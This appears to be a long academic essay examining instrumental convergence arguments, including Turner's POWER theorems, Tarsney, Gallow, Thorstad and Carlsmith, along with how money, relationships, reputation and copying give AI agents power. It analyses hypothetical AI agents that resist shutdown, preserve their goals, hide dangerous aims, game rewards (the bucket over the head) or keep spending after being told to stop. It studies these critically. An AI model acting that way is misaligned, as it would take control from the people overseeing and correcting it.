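The action that is more likely to be best can lead to less POWER than the alternative. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are uniformly distributed and there is almost no discounting, moving to the state with less POWER is best with probability 2/3.

One layout that produces these figures has a waiting room and a corridor. From the corridor, the agent can go to end state B or end state C, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3. From the waiting room, the agent can stay forever or move to the corridor, which gives it three possible places to end up, so the waiting room's POWER is 3/4. The agent starts outside and can enter the corridor directly. It should go to the waiting room only if that is the best of the three places to stay, which happens one time in three. Otherwise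 the waiting room only delays the agent, as ten years of saving would delay someone who already knows she wants to be a doctor.

The two figures differ because POWER averages how much an agent can get, while the probability of being best only counts how often an action is the best one. Entering the waiting room may be far better than the alternative for some goals, and for the others it only delays the agent by a step. Turner and colleagues think the two measures tend to agree when a choice permanently separates two sets of destinations and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. They consider such choices fairly common when actions are irreversible. An agent that can either collect general-purpose means on the way to its goal or go straight there does not face this kind of choice.

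### Ranking positions by the lotteries they offer

Tarsney considers only final outcomes, not rewards along the way. From any position, an agent has a range of strategies, each of which gives it a lottery over outcomes. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney tests four of the possible meanings of "wider". For each, he asks how often an agent with utilities drawn at random under his three conditions would choose the more powerful of two positions.

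| Ranking | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion** | X offers all of Y's lotteries and some others | more often than Y, but not always |
| **Interiority** | X's lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | with probability 1 |
| **Permuted inclusion** | X offers all the lotteries in a relabelled copy of Y's range, and some others | at least as often as Y |
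| **Permuted interiority** | X's lotteries extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of Y's | more often than Y, but not always |

He calls a ranking *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to choose it. So interiority is absolutely convergent, inclusion and permuted interiority are strictly convergent, and permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent.

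Inclusion is the easiest case to check. Suppose Y leads to A for certain, while X allows a choice between A and B. If ties between A and B are negligible, half of all random agents prefer B and choose X. The other half can get A either way, so they choose X or Y with equal probability. A random agent therefore chooses X with probability 3/4.

To illustrate interiority, suppose Y gives outcomes A, B and C a chance of one third each. X lets the agent raise the chance of any one of them to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three does better in X, because it can make its favourite more likely. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this, although saying that they help with *every* end takes some idealisation.

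Permuted inclusion is weaker because the extra options can appeal only to agents that would have gone that way without them. In Tarsney's example, going up gives A a chance of 1/2, B a chance of 1/3 and C a chance of 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, both of which leave C at 1/6. One swaps the chances of A and B, and the other gives A 1/6 and B 2/3. Going down therefore offers the upward lottery with A and B relabelled, plus one more. But any agent that prefers A to B goes up and any agent that prefers B to A goes down, so the extra lottery attracts no agent that wasn't going down already.

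Permuted interiority avoids this. Suppose Y gives outcome A a 60% chance and outcomes B and C 20% each. X gives B the 60% chance and the others 20% each, but also lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. Agents that much prefer A choose Y, and agents that much prefer B choose X. Agents that like A only slightly more than B also choose X, because taking five points away from C matters more to them than A's higher chance under Y, so more agents choose X than Y.

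Tarsney argues that these results support more familiar claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least as much power by inclusion. Free information can't remove lotteries either, for the reason Good gave. Both arguments hold other people's reactions fixed. Dworkin's night cashier could decide never to open the safe, but being able to open it deprives him of the lottery he would prefer, a night without robbers. The lotteries available to him with the combination therefore don't include all those available without it, so he hasn't gained power under the ranking by inclusion.

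The same strictness makes the first two rankings hard to apply. Most real choices close some possibilities and open others, so neither position includes all of the other's possibilities, and neither ranking can order the two positions.

### Why no complete ranking predicts what an agent will choose

A complete ranking, one that covers every pair of positions, would be useful. But Tarsney proves that no such ranking is even weakly convergent without assumptions about the agent's goals beyond his three conditions. The proof holds for three or more outcomes.

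Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, each of which leads to one of three outcomes, A, B or C. In *Remove*, it can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/2. In *Raise*, it can raise one outcome's chance to 3/5, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/5.

| Agent | Expected utility in Remove | Expected utility in Raise |
|---|---|---|
| **Content with all but one outcome (1, 1, 0)** | 1 | 4/5 |
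| **Wants only one outcome (1, 0, 0)** | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses Remove, because it only needs to avoid the one outcome it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please chooses Raise. More generally, if the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the remaining one m, Remove is worth (1 + m)/2 and Raise is worth (3 + m)/5, so Remove is better whenever m is more than 1/3.

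If nearly all possible agents are easy to please, and each outcome is equally likely to be the disliked one, a random agent will almost certainly choose Remove. If nearly all are hard to please, it will almost certainly choose Raise. Both ways of drawing utilities satisfy Tarsney's conditions, provided they leave a little probability for every other kind of agent. A complete ranking must put Remove above Raise, put it below, or rank them equally, and each of these is wrong for at least one of the two populations.

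A further assumption makes an answer possible. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, m is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a random agent chooses Remove two times in three. Its expected utility averages 0.625 in Remove and 0.6 in Raise. POWER can likewise give every state a number because whoever calculates it has already supplied a probability distribution over rewards.

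Measures that don't mention such a distribution still favour some agents. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. On this measure Remove scores about 0.69 and Raise 0.65, although every agent that wants only one outcome would choose Raise. With an exponent of 2, Heitzig and Potham's metric ranks Raise first if the three outcomes are the only goals, but Remove first if every pair, such as "either A or B", also counts as a goal. All these measures are consistent, and each describes the choices of some agents well and others badly.

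### When an agent could get nearly anything

The disagreement disappears as an agent's control becomes complete. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Agents that are easy to please and agents that are hard to please would both want it, because no position can be worth more to either. Absolute power is an idealisation, but expected utility changes gradually with the probabilities, so *nearly* absolute power is almost as attractive.

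Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome it chose with a 99% chance of success. On a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, this position would be worth at least 0.99 to the agent, whatever it wanted. If the agent could gain the position with probability q, but would otherwise get its worst outcome, it does better by trying whenever 0.99 × q is more than it can expect now. An agent that can now expect 0.3 should try if q is above about 30%, and one that can expect 0.95 should try if q is above about 96%.

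So the exception depends on what the agent already has and on whether anyone could get such power. Tarsney says we may learn little from convergence in a world like the present one, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people have nothing close to such power. Pursuing power can also rule out things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

What counts as an outcome also matters. If "the town prospers because its citizens chose well" is a different outcome from "the town prospers because a machine gave the orders", a machine can't bring about the first by giving orders. Tarsney accepts that absolute power may be impossible if one divides outcomes finely enough. He also leaves open how his results apply to agents that object to seeking power in itself. He suggests that, to someone who knows nothing about an agent, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction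 to power. In that case, agents might still choose more power more often than not, though no ranking could be absolutely convergent.

### Is the result trivial?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow warns that it is easy to define power in a way that makes it useful by definition. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, nobody could be worse off for having it. The same is true of birthday candles without drawbacks, yet no one concludes that intelligent machines will stockpile them. Gallow adds that if power means having more options, it may not always be useful, since choosing among more options takes more effort and having them can make other people resentful.

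The detour through the waiting room shows that an agent can have good reason to choose less POWER, so the link between POWER and good choices isn't true by definition. Tarsney notes that his rankings, unlike the definition Gallow criticises, don't depend on the agent's own ends. He admits that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. If one position ranks above another by interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the higher one.

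The 40% example shows how large the risk can be. Suppose an agent can accept a one-third chance of each outcome, or gamble on gaining the ability to raise any outcome it chooses to 40%, leaving the other two at 30% each. If the gamble fails, it gets its worst outcome. If its best, middle and worst outcomes have utilities of 1, m and 0, the safe choice has an expected utility of (1 + m)/3 and a successful gamble has 0.4 + 0.3m. An agent that wants only one outcome should accept a risk of failure of up to about 17%, and an agent equally content with two of them should accept up to about 5%. Any agent with preferences among the three outcomes would therefore accept a 4% risk of getting the one it likes least.

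This answers the charge of triviality for that case, because the conclusion is about a choice in which the agent gives something up, and it holds whatever the agent wants. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with candles, because a free candle can also add lotteries to an agent's range, and some agents would then give something up for one. The theorem shows that they would give up more than nothing, but how much depends on the agent and on which lotteries are added. It does not settle whether pursuing a thing makes sense given what else the agent could do.

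### Who divides up the states?

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection to the theorems on reward functions. He imagines replacing the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which an agent can move freely but which it can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that going to Dreamland is the better choice under most reward functions.

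Suppose an agent can reach the off state and four other end states, with rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability that it prefers to be off is 20%. If its designers replace the off state with sixteen equally harmless states, in which it counts different flocks of sheep, the probability that it prefers a harmless state rises to 80%, even though the change makes no difference to anyone outside the machine.

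Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have two replies. They can accept the result, in which case the danger of agents that resist shutdown has an easy remedy. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the flocks are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second reply but says that defenders who make it give up the counting argument, in which a goal that prizes one flock above everything is as good an example as any other.

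The second reply seems right, and it need not make shutdown attractive. The theorems were supposed to do without claims about what agents are likely to care about. Arguing that a surviving agent's possible effects on the world differ in respects that agents are likely to care about, while the flocks of sheep do not, would rely on such a claim. The same problem arose with the restaurant that served penne, fusilli and macaroni in the same sauce.

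Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by relabelling its goals. Suppose an agent values being off at 3, two places in the left-hand room at 2 each, two places in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down if it can. If we swapped the values of being off and of one place on the right, it would go right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the fact that other values would lead it elsewhere doesn't make it less willing to shut down.

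Thorstad doubts that counting possible sets of values shows that an agent could easily have ended up with different ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but not one he thinks he narrowly escaped. One of the two ways to assign these numbers gives the highest value to a crime. When he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways do. Listing more crimes raises the proportion from a half to three quarters but hardly makes him more dangerous.

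Turner and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They say that some relabellings may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner goes further in his thesis. He says his theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with human ones. That inference requires the process that gives an agent its goals to at least roughly resemble a draw from the relabellings.

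Thorstad points out that the model doesn't include training or the learning of values, so it can't show whether the resemblance holds. He expects a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training data to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a prediction about how training works, and the theorems neither support nor refute it. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the final goals of real AI agents are random or close to random.

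## Does the usefulness of power show that agents will pursue it?

Omohundro and Bostrom expected artificial agents to seek power whatever their final goals were. Their argument relies on what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate as many digits of π as possible. They thought they could still predict some of what it would try to do, because it will calculate more digits if it keeps running, nobody changes its goal, it gets better at thinking, and it has more computers. The same four things would help a machine whose goal was to make paperclips. Bostrom added that people could threaten either machine's plans and that they have resources it could use.

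The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument on this idea. In the version that Thorstad quotes, it makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Building *aligned* agents, which behave as their designers intend, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
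4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly one from which humanity never recovers.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with nearly every goal, an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to want it, and designers will have trouble finding a useful goal that power does not help with.

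### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Thorstad separates three claims that people often make together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- *Goal realization*: certain things, such as resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

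Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad objects that agents, not goals, make decisions, and an agent usually has several goals. He could use more money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, Gallow says a billion dollars might help him, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway.

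To see how these considerations affect a decision, suppose a teacher's life is worth 60 to her as it is, but would be worth 75 with the bank's money and 10 in prison.

| The teacher's situation | Expected utility if she robs the bank | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **She is certain to get away with it and has no scruples** | 75 | 60 |
| **She has a 70% chance of getting away with it and no scruples** | 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 10 = 55.5 | 60 |
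| **She is certain to get away with it, but having robbed people would cost her 20** | 75 − 20 = 55 | 60 |

The money would be equally useful to her in all three cases, but she robs the bank only in the first.

Gallow reports that some people expect acquiring power to have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent than for us. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't allow. This answer seems right about scruples but not about the risk of failure. With enough skill, the teacher in the second row could raise the chance of escape from 70% to nearly 100%, and would then rob the bank. Skill would make no difference to the teacher in the third row. So greater intelligence may remove the risk of failure without removing scruples.

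### What random desires would lead an agent to do

Gallow tests the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random, and asks what she would do if she were rational. He grants for the sake of argument that she has desires, and that training her for a task would not make her more likely to want to do it. His conditions on the draw differ from Tarsney's. No outcome is expected to be better than any other, each outcome's utility is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and how much Sia wants one outcome gives no information about how much she wants another.

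If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, these conditions make her equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is acquiring a fortune. But Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions.

The first is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose Sia can pull one of three levers. Lever A always has the same result, while levers B and C each toss a coin between two results, and all five results are different. The value of A to her is a single random number, but the values of B and C are each an average of two. Averages are less often extreme, so B and C are less likely to be her favourite, and also less likely to be the one she likes least. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to

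√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible results. That gives 1 for lever A and about 0.71 for each of the others. Sia then chooses A with a probability of about 37%, and B and C with about 32% each.

The second bias is towards preserving her desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. Before that, she can let someone change her desires, after which she would certainly take *a*. There are three ways this can end:

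- she keeps her desires and takes *a*
- she keeps her desires and takes *b*
- she changes her desires and takes *a*

Gallow counts the first and last as different outcomes, because Sia might care whether her desires change. If how much she likes each outcome is drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She therefore keeps her desires with probability 2/3, even if she isn't attached to them, because she keeps them in two of the three outcomes.

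The same reasoning produces the third bias, towards keeping later choices available. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first day's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits nine times in ten.

None of these amounts to a general bias towards resources or power. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a pint of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire a fortune would delay the milk. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards. Getting rid of people might reduce the number of choices she faces, since other agents tend to force decisions on her.

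Gallow also shows that a bias towards later choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Only one of her plans is to take the safe option immediately, while many include at least one round of roulette, so other things being equal, an agent with random desires will probably play.

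A bias may also be too small to matter. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that random desires at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

The roulette example also shows how strange these random agents are. Hardly anyone who wanted to build a bridge, write a novel or calculate π would play, because dying would stop them from finishing. Sia plays because the value she places on being dead after one round is unrelated to the value she places on being alive after two. For the same reason, she might love having a billion digits of π calculated on bought computers and hate having the same digits calculated on borrowed ones. A machine that only wanted the digits would value the two outcomes about equally. General-purpose means are most useful to agents like this, which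 don't mind how they reach their goal.

Gallow has a good reason for letting Sia care about such differences, since assuming that she didn't would rule out an agent that would rather not interrupt its calculations to take over the world. But we can allow for such preferences without treating every outcome as unrelated to every other. Tarsney's results in the previous section are more favourable to convergence partly because he lets an agent reach the same outcomes from different positions. As with the flocks of sheep in Dreamland, choosing between the two models requires a view about which differences a real agent would care about.

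### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow considers preserving desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but his derivation assumes that Sia judges the future by her current desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The convergence argument relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply to agents with any ends.

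Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake while she had the goal, so she seems never to have failed to take the means to an end she had at the time.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic responds by adapting one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and can see that she won't get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and reply that means-rationality allows an agent to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when the failure occurs. But the critic argues that Marian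 is irrational because she doesn't take a necessary means to her goal, not because she later fails to achieve it.

The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first day, we would call that irrational at once, and losing the goal would stop the work just as surely. Her case is different if all she wants is never to have an unfulfilled goal. Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference with two sums that an agent might try to maximise:

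Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is that state's value according to the agent's present goals, and Vₜ is its value according to the goals the agent will have at that time. An agent that maximises the first sum has a reason to protect its goals, whereas one that maximises the second would replace them with goals that are very easy to satisfy, much as the prisoner became content with his walk in the yard.

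Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that AI systems might preserve their goals for reasons other than means-rationality. The objection doesn't show that agents are likely to abandon their goals, and he doesn't claim that it does. But the timing problem still shows that the prediction depends on how an agent values the future, as well as on what it wants.

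### More resources than what?

The first of Thorstad's three claims, that resources make success more likely, looks the safest, but Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it is incomplete, because "more likely" requires a comparison. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it would *promote* one of its goals. Bostrom seems to mean by this that it would raise the probability of achieving the goal, but it isn't obvious what the probability has to be higher than.

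Sharadin holds that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative, because doing nothing can't serve as the comparison in every case. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he contacts the university again. Doing nothing is then the only way for him to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. On Sharadin's view, Artie promotes his goal by doing nothing *rather than* sending an email.

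Bostrom's claim about acquiring enormous resources can then mean several things, depending on what the alternative is. Almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with none. But this is dangerous only if those are the only options, and Sharadin suggests that we could provide another by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be more worrying if almost any agent did better with enormous resources than with moderate ones. Sharadin says this is simply false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is just as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

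There are two ways to answer Sharadin, though neither covers all goals. One is to point out that some goals have no natural limit. A machine calculating digits of π could always calculate more with another computer, so a basic income would not satisfy it. Sharadin replies that we have no reason to expect most of a superintelligent agent's goals to be like this. He adds that Bostrom can't assume they are, since Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without any view about what agents want.

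The other answer is that even getting the gum isn't quite certain. The shop might be closed, and a millionaire could send someone to another one. This tiny improvement in the odds would be a sufficient reason to get the million if an agent cared only about gum and could get the money without sacrifice or risk, but not if it had anything else to do with its time. Sharadin sets the strength of such reasons aside in his main argument, though he thinks they are probably very weak. His argument therefore doesn't undermine the first claim for modest resources, but it casts doubt on the claim for extreme ones, which are what matter for disempowering humanity.

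### How far would an agent go?

Many people pursue money, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seriously tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because ruling the world doesn't appeal to most people, and not only because they expect to fail. So even a good argument that agents will seek some power would not show that they will seek enough to disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument tries to close this gap by appealing to misalignment. Thorstad replies that most misalignment would be harmless. An agent that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world for that reason. To be dangerous, an agent would have to object much less than it should to disempowering people, or want something else strongly enough to outweigh its objection. In the teacher's decision, the weight of her scruples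 would have to be much less than 20, or the value of the money much more than 15.

Training can produce the wrong goal in several known ways. In one experiment, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, meant to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts these examples but says that none comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects more capable agents, trained in a wider range of situations, to make such mistakes less often.

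As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that a model can recognise what people would object to, which the agent with the bucket presumably could not. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it had the power to act, because a model can know what people value without valuing it too. Thorstad himself notes that an agent with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

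Carlsmith's fourth claim is also more modest than the third claim Thorstad attacks, which concerns a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's requires only that *some* misaligned agents seek power over people. If companies build thousands of agents, a few bad ones might be enough. But anyone defending the fifth claim would then have to explain how those few could overcome people and all the other agents, some of which might be helping the people.

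Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still think convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power and protect themselves. They also argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones, and that existing alignment methods have a poor record. If both claims are right, they would supply part of what the convergence argument leaves out.

An agent might also dislike power for its own sake. Tarsney replies that an agent is just as likely to value it for its own sake, which is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent. But designers can try to train agents to dislike power, and if they often succeeded, the two attitudes would no longer be equally likely.

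A scruple against taking control from people may matter most when an agent is very capable. As the agent comes closer to being able to do anything it wants, its ordinary goals conflict less, because it could both calculate π and cure cancer. But however capable it became, it could not both take control from people and leave them in control.

The first of Thorstad's three claims therefore has the strongest support, especially for staying in existence and for moderate amounts of general-purpose resources. The second also requires that an agent act on lasting goals and judge the future by them. Seeking power must have a good enough chance of success to justify its drawbacks, and it must not conflict with anything the agent cares about more. The third requires either that many agents have goals that moderate resources can't satisfy and too little concern for human control to hold them back, or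 that a few such agents be able to overcome everyone else. These further premises are about how designers train agents, what the agents come to value and what opportunities they have, so an argument that starts from ignorance of the agents' goals can't establish them.

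## Which human sources of power carry over to artificial agents

Hobbes wrote his list of powers for people, who can own land, make friends and die. To see how much of it applies to a machine, suppose that Rosa, a beekeeper, inherits $10,000 and decides to hold a beekeeping conference. A friend introduces her to Lena, who manages a university's lecture halls and knows most of the people in the city who hire speakers. A small events firm plans a rival conference and gives the job to an *AI agent*, a program that plans a task and carries it out by sending emails, filling in web forms and making payments. The firm lets the agent spend up to $10,000 from the firm's account and puts it in touch with Lena.

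At first Rosa and the agent can do much the same things, such as pay for a hall, order lunch and book a speaker's train, but differences appear when something changes.

| | Rosa | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The conference is off** | She spends the money on a van, or saves it | The firm decides what happens to the money |
| **The caterer takes the money and never comes** | She can sue | The firm can sue |
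| **The firm, or Rosa's employer, no longer wants them** | She keeps her money and Lena's number | It loses access to both |
| **A year passes with nothing to do** | She has to pay rent | It needs nothing, if someone keeps the files |

### Money it can spend but not own

Rosa can use the money for many different purposes, but the agent can buy only what the firm allows, and the firm can cancel its card. Still, an agent with access to a large company's account could, like a human purchasing officer, spend far more of the company's money in a week than Rosa will spend in her life, without owning any of it.

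The law accounts for much of this difference. In the United States, as Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains, an AI system can manage assets but can't own them, and a person or company is responsible for everything it does. If a firm's agent orders 300 lunches, the caterer will expect the firm to pay. It is less clear whether the firm must honour a deal that nobody there foresaw. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers deals that an AI system might make for its own purposes. The other side could break such a deal without penalty, and the system's owner could take whatever the system had earned or delete the system.

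Courts can hold people responsible for an agent's actions without treating the agent as a person. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* discusses a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. According to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), California has since January 2026 barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

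Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, and *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor also warned of trees owning themselves. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* names North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as others. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from recognising AI, plants, land or the weather as legal persons. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). An Ohio bill would stop AI systems from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

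Other governments have proposed nearly the opposite. Delaware has drafted a law that would let an AI agent run a company that could own assets and bring lawsuits. Each company would still need a member, either a person or another organisation, who had to keep it adequately funded. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that lawmakers will probably consider the draft in January 2027. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill in 2026 for "non-human corporations", which AI agents would own and operate without needing any human shareholders. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes his argument with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who objected that legal personhood would give an AI a master key to the financial and political system, and that the threat of prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that the authorities could fine such a company, seize its assets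 or dissolve it. The blogger Lopušek writes in *Neľudská osoba* that the bill's text still requires a human administrator.

Someone can have the power to spend money without legally owning it, as a thief does. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* notes that agents can already create cryptocurrency wallets. If an agent alone had the key to one, it could keep paying anyone who accepted the coins, even after the firm running it had told it to stop. So the law limits what an agent can do with money only as far as banks and sellers enforce it.

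### What an agent can offer a friend

Lena is useful to Rosa in ways neither can list in advance. Suppose Rosa finds a conference speaker for Lena at short notice. They come to like each other, and both would be embarrassed if the conference went badly. Two years later, Lena might recommend Rosa for a job that didn't exist when they met.

The agent can write to Lena every week without forgetting anything she has told it. It can also do something for her in return, such as sorting out next term's timetable. But whether it can return today's favour in two years depends on the firm, which may have replaced it by then. The agent also does not share her risk in a way she can recognise. If the conference fails, the firm loses a deposit, and the agent has no career or friends to lose. Lena therefore has less reason to trust its good faith and more reason to ask what she is getting out of the arrangement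 now.

Dependence can take the place of loyalty. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that few people can get unlimited affection, patience and understanding from other people, and that developers can make AI systems that supply all three. A survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, as cited in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. An agent can keep up thousands of these relationships at once, while Rosa can have dinner with only one or two people in an evening.

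By Emerson's principle, someone who depends on a service gives power to whoever controls it, usually the company that provides it. If Lena lets the agent handle all the hall bookings, and after a year nobody in her office remembers how to make them, the events firm can double its price. The agent gains power of its own only if it can give or withhold help for purposes the firm didn't choose, for instance by favouring some events over others without anyone noticing.

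Governments can also restrict this source of power for artificial agents in ways they could not sensibly restrict it for Rosa. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that stops chatbots from suggesting to users under 18 that they have a personal relationship with the chatbot.

### Whose good name is it?

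Rosa keeps her reputation when she leaves an employer, and people who remember her work may hire her elsewhere. Her reputation also gives her a reason to behave well, since she will bear the consequences of whatever Lena says about her.

An agent's reputation depends on what people take "the same agent" to mean. Suppose the developer sells access to its model, and a thousand identical copies each arrange one event. If each copy has an independent 1 in 500 chance of cheating a supplier, the chance that at least one cheats is about 86%. Rosa could have the same fault and arrange ten events in a year with only a 2% chance that anyone would find out. Copies can therefore build an informative record in a day, and if one cheats, suppliers have good reason to be wary of the others. This holds only if the copies have similar instructions. A copy told to cut costs by any means may behave quite differently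 from the rest.

A new version can break the connection between a name and the agent that earned its reputation, because the developer can keep the name and change the model. The developer can also give the same model a new name, as the postcard dealer did with his accounts on eBay. Either way, the reputation belongs to the developer. It may help the agent book a hall from Lena, but the agent can't take it to another firm. A copy that the firm will soon delete also has no future business to lose by cheating, unless it cares what happens to the other copies or to the developer.

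### Skills that anyone can copy

A person needs years of training to become an expert, and nobody can copy what she has learned into someone else's head. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems can be replicated for the cost of the computing. Suppose running a copy of the agent costs $4 an hour and a human assistant costs $25. Rosa's $10,000 then buys 400 hours of human help, while the same sum buys 2,500 hours of the agent's work. The firm could run fifty copies at once for fifty hours each and finish in just over two days.

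Copying an agent doesn't multiply its contacts, though. Lena has a limited number of halls and limited patience, so fifty copies writing to her won't get more from her than one would.

Copying also weakens each copy's position. If Rosa is the only person in the city who can run a beekeeping conference, she can ask for a higher fee. No copy of the agent can bargain this way, because the firm can start another one in seconds. The same skill therefore gives the firm more power-to but gives each copy hardly any power-over the people who use it.

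An agent may also have less reason than a person to keep itself running. Rosa's skills and plans end when she dies, so she has good reason to spend money on staying alive. The firm, however, can pause the agent for a year and restart it where it left off. If all the agent wants is for the conference to take place, it loses nothing when the firm deletes it and gives the job to another copy, but it does lose something if the firm replaces it with a system that will cancel the conference. Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about survival therefore supports keeping *some* system working towards the goal, and only sometimes keeping this one running.

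Owners tend to want to replace an agent in just the cases where the agent has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram the system with less overlap.

### Many aims, or one instruction?

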